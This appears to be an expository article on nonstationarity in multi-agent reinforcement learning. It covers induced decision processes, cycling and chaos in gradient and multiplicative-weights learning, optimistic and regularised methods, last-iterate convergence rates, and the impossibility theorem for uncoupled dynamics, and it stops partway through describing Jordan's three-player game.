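# Nonstationarity from co-adapting agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

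## What changes for a learner when others learn too?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in a shared environment, such as a market, a road junction or a game. Most of the theory comes from the single-agent case, where the environment's rules stay fixed. That assumption fails when the other agents learn too, because each agent's environment includes the others' behaviour, which keeps changing. This change is called nonstationarity. Often the agent partly causes it, because the others learn from what it does, and the nonstationarity is then called endogenous.

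### From one agent to several

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$, which is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is usually a sum of rewards where a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) identify the model's key assumption as stationarity, which means that transition probabilities and reward distributions do not change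 over time. Under this assumption, an optimal policy stays optimal and old experience remains good evidence about the environment.

A Markov game, originally called a stochastic game, extends the model to several agents. In each state, all agents choose an action at the same time. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the combination of actions. For agent $i$, the other agents are called co-players, and $a_{-i}$ stands for their combined actions. The transition function becomes $P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})$, and agent $i$'s reward is $R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$.

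Now suppose, for the moment, that the co-players' policies stay fixed and depend only on the current state. All agents choose simultaneously, so in state $s$ the co-players pick $a_{-i}$ with probability $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)$ whatever agent $i$ does. The probability that they pick $a_{-i}$ and that the state then moves to $s'$ is the product $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})$. Adding up over everything the co-players might do gives

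$$P_i(s'|s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

$$R_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

The co-players no longer appear on the left-hand sides, which define an ordinary single-agent MDP called the induced decision process of agent $i$. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, use the same construction with costs in place of rewards. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proved that for every policy agent $i$ might follow, its sequence of states and actions has the same probabilities, and its expected return has the same value, in the full game as in the induced process.

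But the formulas depend on the co-players' policies, so the results of a learner's actions can change as its co-players learn. Suppose a heavy door opens only if two robots push at once. While the other robot pushes nine times in ten, the learner's push opens the door with probability 0.9. If the other robot later learns to spend its time elsewhere and pushes only two times in ten, the same push works with probability 0.2.

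### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest example with real conflict. Two players each show heads or tails. The learner wins 1 if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent's payoff is the reverse.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner shows heads** | learner +1, opponent −1 | learner −1, opponent +1 |
| **Learner shows tails** | learner −1, opponent +1 | learner +1, opponent −1 |

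If the opponent shows heads with probability $q$, the learner's average payoff is $q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot(-1)=2q-1$ for heads and $1-2q$ for tails. At $q=0.7$, heads yields +0.4. If $q$ falls to 0.3, heads yields −0.4 and tails becomes the better action, even though the payoff table is the same. A learner that always showed heads would go from gaining to losing on average. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) characterises the problem as one in which an agent's return can change even when the environment and the agent's own policy do not.

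Malenfant bounds how far the induced process can drift by how much the co-players' policies change. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between their old and new policies, meaning the largest change in the probability of any set of actions, in whichever state that change is greatest. Then no average reward in the induced process shifts by more than $2R_{\max}D$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. In the example, $D=0.4$ and $R_{\max}=1$, so the limit is 0.8, which the actual drop from +0.4 to −0.4 reaches. A similar bound holds for the transitions. So if co-players learn slowly, the environment drifts slowly too, at least from one update to the next.

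### Who moves the target

What a learner can do about drift depends on its source. Sometimes the environment changes, as when the house doubles the stakes or the door's hinge rusts. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates such changes from changes in the other agents' policies, which can shift the effective dynamics even when the environment stays the same. Co-players can change for reasons unrelated to the learner, such as an opponent who, out of habit, shows heads with probability 0.7 on weekdays and 0.3 at weekends. Co-players can also change because of what the learner does.

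*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of learning in changing environments, classifies nonstationarity by its cause. Nonstationarity is passive if it evolves independently of the agent's behaviour, active if the agent's behaviour affects it, and hybrid if both kinds of cause are at work. A rusting hinge and people's weekend habits are both passive changes, which the learner can track or forecast. The survey classifies multi-agent learning as hybrid because an agent can influence how others learn but can't control it.

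Suppose the matching-pennies opponent starts at $q=0.7$, lowers $q$ by 0.1 after every block of rounds in which the learner showed heads, and raises it by 0.1 after every block of tails. This is a sensible rule for a player that profits from mismatches. A learner that sticks with heads because it first yields +0.4 per round earns +0.4, +0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4 per round in the first five blocks. A learner that alternates blocks of heads and tails earns +0.4, −0.2, +0.4, −0.2 and so on, an average of +0.1 for as long as it continues. The opponent followed the same rule in both cases, but the learners faced different sequences of induced decision processes because their own actions changed $q$. With the weekday-and-weekend opponent, both would have faced the same sequence.

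Ordinary Markov games cannot represent this influence because they don't model the co-players' learning rules. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer et al., 2022) adds these rules in an "active Markov game", where every agent has policy parameters $\theta^i$ and an update rule that produces the next parameters from the current ones and the latest experience. That experience includes everyone's actions, so each agent's action is an input to each co-player's next update. If two learners keep adapting to each other, their policies may cycle, as *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos et al., 2019) illustrates with rock-paper-scissors.

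### Fixed co-players with a memory

A problem can be stationary even when the other player responds to the learner. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. To a learner that keeps no record of the past, defection seems to earn 5 points in some rounds and 1 in others, because its description of the state leaves out its own last move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat is a stationary strategy, since it depends only on past actions and not on the round number.

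Against tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learner's problem becomes a two-state MDP if the state is the learner's own last move. After cooperation, cooperating again earns 3 and defecting earns 5. After defection, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. The learner's new move is the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the "cooperated" state, cooperating forever is worth 30, defecting forever 14, and alternating between defection and cooperation about 26.3. Any standard single-agent method that tries every move often enough can learn to cooperate forever. Pavlov, another strategy, cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. Against Pavlov, the state has to include both players' last moves, which makes four states.

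Malenfant notes, however, that the memory has to go into the state, and that if the learner cannot observe it, the resulting model has hidden variables and need not be an MDP that the learner can work with.

The same approach also applies to learning, because a learning program is a fixed rule whose memory is its parameters. Kerzreho (2025), in *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games*, combined all the learners' parameters into one vector, joined it to the record of the current step of the game, and obtained a single Markov chain with a fixed transition kernel. If the learners' step sizes shrink on a schedule, the state must also include the time. Kim and colleagues describe how such a joint system can settle into a stationary periodic distribution over states and policies together, in which the policies themselves may keep cycling.

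So a system of learning agents can be stationary as a whole even though each agent in it faces a changing problem, and whether the problem is nonstationary depends on what the state includes. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* shows more generally that any MDP with changing rewards and transitions is equivalent to a stationary one with an unobserved variable. This equivalence helps theorists study long-run behaviour. It is much less help to an agent in the system, which does not normally see its co-players' parameters or update rules and, without further structure, might need its entire history to make up for that.

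### Where the convergence proof breaks

Q-learning, a standard single-agent algorithm, shows exactly which assumption gives way. It keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After a step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the agent updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

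The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight the new experience gets. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the estimate move any distance, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die down. All of these conditions can hold in a Markov game where the other agents are also learning.

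Watkins and Dayan's problem set-up assumes that the average reward depends only on the state and the action, and that the next state follows a fixed law. A co-player that learns violates this assumption. Their proof represents each past experience as a card in a deck. Drawing from the deck in a certain way yields an artificial decision process for which the current Q-table is exactly optimal. As the deck grows, this process approaches the real one, because under the assumption the cards are unbiased samples of the real process. When a co-player learns, the cards are no longer unbiased, because old ones record what an action earned against a policy that the co-player has since dropped.

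The resulting error is easy to compute in matching pennies. Rounds do not affect one another, so the future term can be dropped, and with a learning rate of $1/n$ on the $n$th play, the Q-value of heads is the average of past payoffs. After 1,000 plays of heads at $q=0.7$ and 1,000 more at $q=0.3$, its expected value is 0, although the true value was +0.4 before the switch and −0.4 after it. A constant learning rate of 0.1 reduces the weight of old payoffs faster. Starting from +0.4 at the switch, the estimate has the right sign, on average, from the seventh play on. But the squares of a constant rate sum to infinity, so the estimate keeps fluctuating, and an adaptive opponent may change its strategy again before the seventh play.

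When others learn too, a learner also no longer has a single optimum to converge to, because each combination of co-players' policies has its own table of optimal Q-values. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, show this dependence by writing the co-players' policies as a subscript on an agent's optimal Q-values. They remarked that no analytical results existed at the time on plain Q-learning in stochastic games. In their own algorithm, every agent freezes its policy for long stretches so that everyone's environment is stationary within each stretch, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) explains.

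Although the theorem no longer applies, a naive learner, which improves its own return as if its co-players were fixed, does not necessarily fail. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, notes that such learners may fail to converge outside some special settings but often do acceptably in practice.

### What learning could settle on

If each agent's optimal policy depends on the others' policies, we need another way to describe where learning might end. The basic concept is the best response, a policy that earns the most against given co-player policies and is therefore optimal in the decision process they induce. In matching pennies, the best response to an opponent that shows heads with probability 0.7 is to show heads every time.

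A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen policies, each of which is a best response to the others. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads at random half the time. Neither can then raise their expected payoff above 0 by switching policy. If the opponent favoured heads, the learner would do best by always showing heads, and the opponent would then do better by favouring tails. Arslan and Yüksel cite the general result that every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state, though these policies may have to randomise, as they do in matching pennies. If everyone keeps to an equilibrium, the co-players' policies stay fixed and no longer cause nonstationarity. However, learners may not reach an equilibrium, and there may be more than one, as when everyone could drive on the left or everyone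 could drive on the right.

Regret measures a learner's record without asking what the others are up to. Over $T$ rounds of a one-shot game with payoff $u_i$, agent $i$'s regret is

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a,a_{-i}^t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)$$

that is, what the best single action would have earned against the moves the co-players actually made, minus what the agent did earn. Suppose the opponent showed heads in seven rounds of ten and the learner broke even. Showing heads throughout would have earned +4, so the regret is 4, or 0.4 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret goes to zero as the rounds go on.

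The comparison holds the co-players' past moves fixed, which is harmless only if those moves would have been the same whatever the learner did. An agent that defects against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds collects 5 points once and 1 point ninety-nine times, for a total of 104. Its regret is zero, because no fixed action would have scored higher against the moves tit-for-tat made. Yet cooperating from the start would have earned 300. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that the standard definition of regret is inadequate against adversaries that adapt, and researchers have proposed several variants for that reason.

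The equilibrium concept that corresponds to regret is the coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play from which no agent gains by committing in advance to one alternative policy. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the agents' actions may be correlated. For example, suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go, each loses 10. A traffic light lets one or the other through with equal probability, so each driver gets 0.5 on average. If the other driver obeys the light, a driver who commits to always going gets 1 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −4.5, and one who commits to always waiting gets 0, so both do worse than they would by following the light.

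Regret divided by $T$ is the average amount an agent could have gained, over the record of joint play, by such a commitment. If every agent's average regret goes to zero, the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, a classical result that Yorulmaz and colleagues recall for one-shot games. This result concerns the average over the entire history, and the policies in use at the end, called the last iterate, can look quite different. For example, if two matching-pennies players cycle through the four outcomes (both heads, heads against tails, both tails, tails against heads), their average play matches the equilibrium even though neither player ever stops switching.

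## Why do simple learners chase each other in cycles?

Two learners playing matching pennies can chase each other forever. Suppose the learner shows heads with probability $p$ and the opponent with probability $q$, and set $x=2p-1$ and $y=2q-1$. Each number measures how far a player is from an even mix of heads and tails, with +1 meaning always heads and −1 always tails. The learner's average payoff is $f(x,y)=xy$, and the opponent's is $-xy$.

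Let both be naive learners that follow the gradient, so that each changes its own number in the direction that raises its own payoff. The slope of $xy$ in $x$ is $y$, and the slope of $-xy$ in $y$ is $-x$. If they adjust continuously,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-x$$

When both players favour heads, the learner moves further towards heads to get more matches, while the opponent moves towards tails to avoid them. Once the opponent favours tails, the learner starts moving towards tails too. Once the learner also favours tails, the opponent moves back towards heads. The squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, changes at the rate $2xy-2yx=0$, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, completing a lap every $2\pi$ units of time.

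Real algorithms take steps of some finite size $\eta$. If both players move at once, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t$$

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

Each step follows a tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside it. With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance from the center grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$. From a start at $x=0.5$, $y=0$, the formula gives the opponent a slightly negative probability of heads at step 141, and the program has to set it to zero. A smaller step slows the spiral but does not reverse it. If the players take turns, so that the opponent reacts to the learner's new policy, $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ stays constant and they move around an ellipse.

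The learners cycle because the matrix of the continuous system, $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$, has eigenvalues $\pm i$. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which a deviation grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the rate at which it rotates, so these eigenvalues produce pure rotation. A discrete step of size $\eta$ multiplies by $1\pm i\eta$, whose absolute value $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ is above 1, so the deviation also grows. A single agent that climbs one fixed smooth function never rotates in this way, because its matrix consists of second derivatives and is symmetric, and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. In matching pennies, the two learners climb opposite functions, so the off-diagonal entries have opposite signs.

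### How general the cycling is

The same thing happens to a large family of standard algorithms called "follow the regularised leader". Each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far, and plays the mix of actions that maximises this total minus a penalty. If the penalty is negative entropy, which discourages concentrated mixes, the result is the multiplicative weights algorithm. A quadratic penalty gives an algorithm related to gradient play.

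*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies the continuous-time version in two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, meaning one that uses every action. It proves that from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. An action's payoff depends on the other player's mix and not on one's own, so the motion preserves volume when plotted in terms of the differences between action totals. This means a cloud of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. Another quantity stays constant, as the radius does in the $xy$ game, and keeps the trajectories bounded. The result then follows from Poincaré's recurrence theorem.

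The two players may use different penalties, and the result extends to networks of players in pairwise zero-sum games. If no equilibrium uses certain actions, the probability of choosing them falls to zero and the cycling continues among the rest. These learners converge only in games with a single equilibrium in pure (non-random) strategies. Even when they cycle, each player's average regret falls quickly, in proportion to $1/t$, whatever the other does.

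In discrete time, play spirals outward again. Multiplicative weights multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta\times\text{payoff}}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, never falls between an interior equilibrium and current play. They also proved that play drifts to the boundary, where some action has a probability close to zero. Different or even decreasing step sizes do not prevent the drift. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) contains a similar result for a stochastic version of the algorithm. For fixed-step gradient play in games where each player has two actions, as in the example above, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) showed in *Fast and Furious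 Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that after finitely many rounds, at least one player is always playing a pure strategy.

With three actions, the trajectory can also become unpredictable. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated continuous-time reinforcement learning in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a tie gives one player $\epsilon$ and the other $-\epsilon$, so the game is still zero-sum. At $\epsilon=0$ the trajectories were regular. At $\epsilon=0.25$, three of the five starting points with published measurements led to chaos, and at $\epsilon=0.5$ four did. In the most chaotic case, the gap between two nearby trajectories grew by a factor of about 2.7 every 16 units of time. Regular and chaotic trajectories lay so close together that one could not tell in advance which kind a given starting point would produce.

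### Why averages settle

On the circle, $dy/dt=-x$, so the average of $x$ over a time $T$ equals $(y(0)-y(T))/T$. Since $y$ stays bounded, this average goes to zero as $T$ grows. The same holds for the average of $y$. The players' average policies therefore converge to equal mixing, even though their current policies keep cycling.

Regret extends the argument to all two-player zero-sum games. When we add the two players' regrets, the payoffs they received cancel out, because one player's gain is the other's loss. This leaves $T$ times the duality gap, which is the sum of what a best response would earn against each player's average policy. The duality gap also equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, where a policy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent earns against it than in equilibrium play. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and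 colleagues, 2025) states that if total regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average policies converge to equilibrium at the rate of regret divided by $T$. The paper also cites a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for fixed-step gradient play in two-action zero-sum games, so the average policies there converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ even while the players jump between pure strategies.

Whether this is good enough depends on whether the final policy is the average or a snapshot. In the $xy$ game, the exploitability of a policy $x$ is $|x|$. On a circle of radius 0.5, the average policy's exploitability goes to zero, but a snapshot can lose as much as 0.5 per round to an opponent that has worked it out. Someone who trains a neural network normally deploys its current weights, which are a snapshot.

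Averaging a network's weights does not produce the average policy, because the network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Take a policy with a single weight $w$ that shows heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. The probability is 0.5 at $w=0$ and 0.98 at $w=4$, which average to 0.74, but the average weight $w=2$ gives 0.88. The mismatch can be far worse in a large network. One can store many snapshots and pick one at random for each match, or train another network to imitate the mixture, but both take extra memory or computation. In *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) give this obstacle as one reason to look for algorithms whose policies themselves converge. Another is that agents that learn while deployed should end up actually playing well.

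### Anticipating the other player's next step

Sato and colleagues point out that when an opponent's learning follows a regular path, a player could profit by extrapolating that path, even crudely. If both players extrapolate, the cycle in the $xy$ game disappears.

The trouble with the plain step is that the learner responds to $y_t$ while the opponent is already moving to $y_{t+1}$. Suppose each could respond to the other's next policy, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_{t+1}$ and $y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_{t+1}$. The squared distance would then shrink by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ per step, because this is the plain step run backwards. The next policy is unknown, but the learner can guess that the latest change will repeat itself, which gives $y_{t+1}\approx y_t+(y_t-y_{t-1})=2y_t-y_{t-1}$. Putting the guess into the formula, and doing the same for the opponent, gives the optimistic gradient step:

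$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta(2x_t-x_{t-1})$$

Each player needs only its own gradient from this round and the previous one, and nothing about the other's payoffs.

The players still circle, but they spiral inwards. After the first few steps, each step multiplies the squared distance by $\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}\big)$ (for $\eta$ below ½), which is less than 1 and roughly $1-\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance after 100 steps is 0.61 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times for plain steps.

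Popov proved in 1980 that optimistic gradient play converges in the last iterate (recounted in Orabona, 2026, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*). The proof covers every smooth game in which one player minimises and the other maximises a function that is convex in the first player's choice and concave in the second's. It requires a step size $\eta$ below $1/(3L)$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradients change. In the $xy$ game $L=1$, so $\eta=0.1$ is small enough.

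Multiplicative weights also has an optimistic version, which uses the same extrapolation in the exponent. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that it converges in zero-sum matrix games with a unique equilibrium. In June 2026, Orabona removed the uniqueness condition and extended the result to smooth convex–concave games.

### Pulling policies towards a reference

Regularisation towards a reference policy damps the cycle in a different way. Each player pays a penalty for straying from some fixed policy, such as equal mixing or an earlier version of itself. In the $xy$ game with a quadratic penalty of strength $\tau$ and reference point $(x_r,y_r)$, continuous gradient play becomes

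$$\frac{dx}{dt}=y-\tau(x-x_r),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-x-\tau(y-y_r)$$

The eigenvalues are now $-\tau\pm i$. The negative real part damps the rotation, and discrete steps converge as long as $\eta<2\tau/(1+\tau^2)$. With $\eta=0.1$, they converge for any $\tau$ slightly above 0.05. At $\tau=0.1$, with equal mixing as the reference, the distance after 100 steps is again 0.61 times its starting value.

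This works so well because the reference is already the equilibrium, which a designer would not normally know. With the reference at $x_r=0.5$, $y_r=0$, the players settle at about $x=0.005$, $y=-0.05$, so a best-responding player could win 0.05 per round against the opponent. A weaker penalty reduces this bias but also damps the cycling less. Alternatively, the players can wait until play settles, make the resulting policies the new reference, and repeat. In this game, each reset cuts the distance from the equilibrium about tenfold.

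Mistakes can similarly damp the cycles. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, added random errors to several learning models and found that the errors can suppress chaos and lead play to the Nash equilibrium, though cycles and chaos remained under other patterns of error. Gradually forgetting old payoffs also adds friction, but *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* describes limit cycles and chaos in learners that forget this way. So friction doesn't guarantee convergence outside simple cases like the $xy$ game.

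### How a long memory delays convergence

An algorithm that is certain to converge can still take extremely long. Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, traced this problem to learners that keep all their past payoffs in a running total, as optimistic multiplicative weights does. Their example has two actions per player and a small parameter $\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, the row player's losses, which the column player tries to maximise, are:

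| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 about 99% of the time, and the column player mixes almost evenly. Starting from equal mixing, column 2 looks much better to the column player, who moves there. Row 1 is then the better row, and the row player soon chooses it almost always. Column 1 is now better for the column player, but only by $\delta = 0.01$ per round, so the column player takes on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds to come back. Meanwhile, row 1's lead in the row player's running totals keeps growing. When the column player finally favours column 1, row 2 becomes the better row, but the row player doesn't switch until its new losses have cancelled row 1's lead. That takes on the order of $1/\delta$ further rounds. For much of this time, the column player leans so far towards column 1 that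 a row player who switched to row 2 at once would lose much less than in equilibrium. For any number of rounds, there is a $\delta$ for which the last iterate is still far from equilibrium.

Optimistic gradient play adjusts the current policy directly instead of keeping such a total. It caps probabilities at 100%, so once the row player always chooses row 1, further evidence for row 1 isn't stored. The policy starts to shift toward row 2 as soon as row 2 becomes better. In every zero-sum game of a given size, the duality gap of the last iterate falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, up to a constant. Cai, Farina and colleagues note that the optimistic leader algorithm with the same quadratic penalty has no such guarantee, so the difference comes from the running total, not the penalty.

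Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, showed that when the equilibrium is unique and interior, each step of optimistic multiplicative weights reduces the KL divergence from it by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$ times the variance of the payoffs across each player's actions, weighted by how often the player uses them. This variance is tiny when a player almost always takes one action, so progress nearly stops at the boundary. Convergence is exponential in $T$, but its rate contains a factor of roughly $e^{-1/\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. This factor is about 0.00005 at $\delta=0.1$ and about 0.000000002 at $\delta=0.05$. They also proved that this dependence on $\delta$ cannot be improved.

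A weaker goal, producing at least one policy pair that is hard to exploit, is easier to reach. Cai, Farina and colleagues showed that in games with two actions per player and an interior equilibrium, optimistic multiplicative weights produces a policy pair within $T$ rounds whose duality gap is at most of order $T^{-1/6}$. In 2026 Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues improved this bound to $T^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. But a policy pair that is hard to exploit may still be far from the equilibrium. For any $T$, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues found a game in which every policy pair up to round $T$ differs from the equilibrium by at least a third in total variation distance. Picking a round at random does not work well either, because the average duality gap over all rounds can fall as slowly as $1/\log T$.

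*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) avoids slow last-iterate convergence by having each player run an ordinary algorithm internally but play the running average of its outputs. Since payoffs are linear, the payoff vector $\bar u^t$ that a player observes in round $t$ is the average of the vectors that the players' internal outputs would have produced so far. The player can therefore recover the latest vector as $t\bar u^t-(t-1)\bar u^{t-1}$ and feed it to the internal algorithm. The last iterate then converges as fast as the internal algorithm's average, which can be as fast as $1/T$. But every player has to use the method, and averaging policies is still difficult with neural networks.

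All these rates assume that players learn what every action would have earned, but under bandit feedback a player sees only the payoff of the action it took. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2026), in *The Harder Path*, proved that if the players learn without communicating, no algorithm can guarantee a last-iterate rate better than $T^{-1/4}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for averages. At these rates, reducing exploitability tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds for the last iterate and 100 times as many for averages. They also gave two algorithms that achieve the $T^{-1/4}$ rate up to logarithmic factors, one of which uses regularisation. The earlier bound was $T^{-1/8}$, which would require 100 million times as many rounds for the same improvement. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026)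 reaches the same $T^{-1/4}$ rate for more general sets of strategies.

### What changes in general-sum games

When a game is not zero-sum, average policies are no longer guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium, because the proof needs the players' actual payoffs to cancel out. Low regret then guarantees only that the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and players who each follow their own average from that record can do much worse. The two drivers who obey a traffic light each go half the time and get 0.5 on average. If each goes at random half the time, independently of the other, both go in a quarter of their encounters, and each averages −2.25. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players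 do.

Cycling can also lower average payoffs. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, even the chaotic trajectories earned the equilibrium payoff on average, though with larger swings along the way. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) contrasts this with games in which large populations with closely aligned interests share resources. In those games, learners with fixed step sizes can fall into chaos and do worse on average than in equilibrium because they keep failing to coordinate.

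Some general-sum games produce no cycles. If both players receive $xy$, the eigenvalues are +1 and −1, and gradient play from almost any start reaches an equilibrium at a corner, where both players always show the same face. Harmonic games have the rotating structure of matching pennies but need not be zero-sum. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses from all possible one-player deviations, multiplied by suitable positive weights, sum to zero whatever the players are currently doing. In matching pennies, for example, one player would always gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2.

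*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat et al., 2026) proves that optimistic leader algorithms converge exponentially fast in harmonic games with any number of players, under a mild regularity condition. When the game is also built from pairwise interactions, the non-optimistic versions move away from equilibrium. Any game with finitely many actions per player splits into a harmonic part and a part where incentives align, but convergence in games that combine the two is much less well understood.

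Simple learners may fail to settle down even in typical games. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with randomly generated payoffs and many actions. As the number of players grew, the range of parameters in which learning settled at a fixed point shrank to nothing, leaving cycles and chaos. Even averaging can fail in general-sum games. Shapley showed this with a game in which fictitious play, where each player best-responds to the other's average past play, never settles down. Impossibility theorems also limit what any learner that knows only its own payoffs can achieve.

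## Can learners that know only their own payoffs always reach a Nash equilibrium?

Optimistic gradient play converges in matching pennies, where plain gradient play never does. But Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no algorithm in a large class of learning rules reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. They called a rule uncoupled if an agent's update does not depend on the other agents' payoff functions. The agent may still observe the other agents' actions and use its own payoffs in any way. Gradient play, multiplicative weights and their optimistic versions are all uncoupled.

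### What the theorem assumes

The players adjust their mixed strategies in continuous time. If $x$ is the list of everyone's current strategies and $u^i$ is player $i$'s payoff function, an uncoupled rule has the form

$$\frac{dx^i}{dt}=F^i(x;u^i)$$

The rule is deterministic, does not change over time, and is smooth, meaning that $F^i$ has continuous derivatives in $x$. Its only inputs are $u^i$ and current play, so the player cannot remember earlier rounds.

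Hart and Mas-Colell considered families of games in which each game has a single Nash equilibrium. A rule succeeds if, in every game of the family, play converges to the equilibrium from every starting point and stays there. They also required every eigenvalue of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at the equilibrium) to have a negative real part, so that the equilibrium is stable and small deviations from it die out exponentially.

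The theorem is that for certain games, no uncoupled rule always reaches a Nash equilibrium in all games with nearly the same payoffs, however narrowly "nearly" is defined. If the rule doesn't have to be uncoupled, the players can move straight towards the equilibrium $x^*$ by following $dx/dt=x^*-x$. This rule isn't uncoupled because calculating $x^*$ requires everyone's payoffs.

### Three players who want to mismatch

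The proof is short for a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who matches their target gets 0. Otherwise, player $i$ gets $a_i$ for showing heads against tails, and 1 for showing tails against heads. In Jordan's game, all three $a_i$ equal 1.

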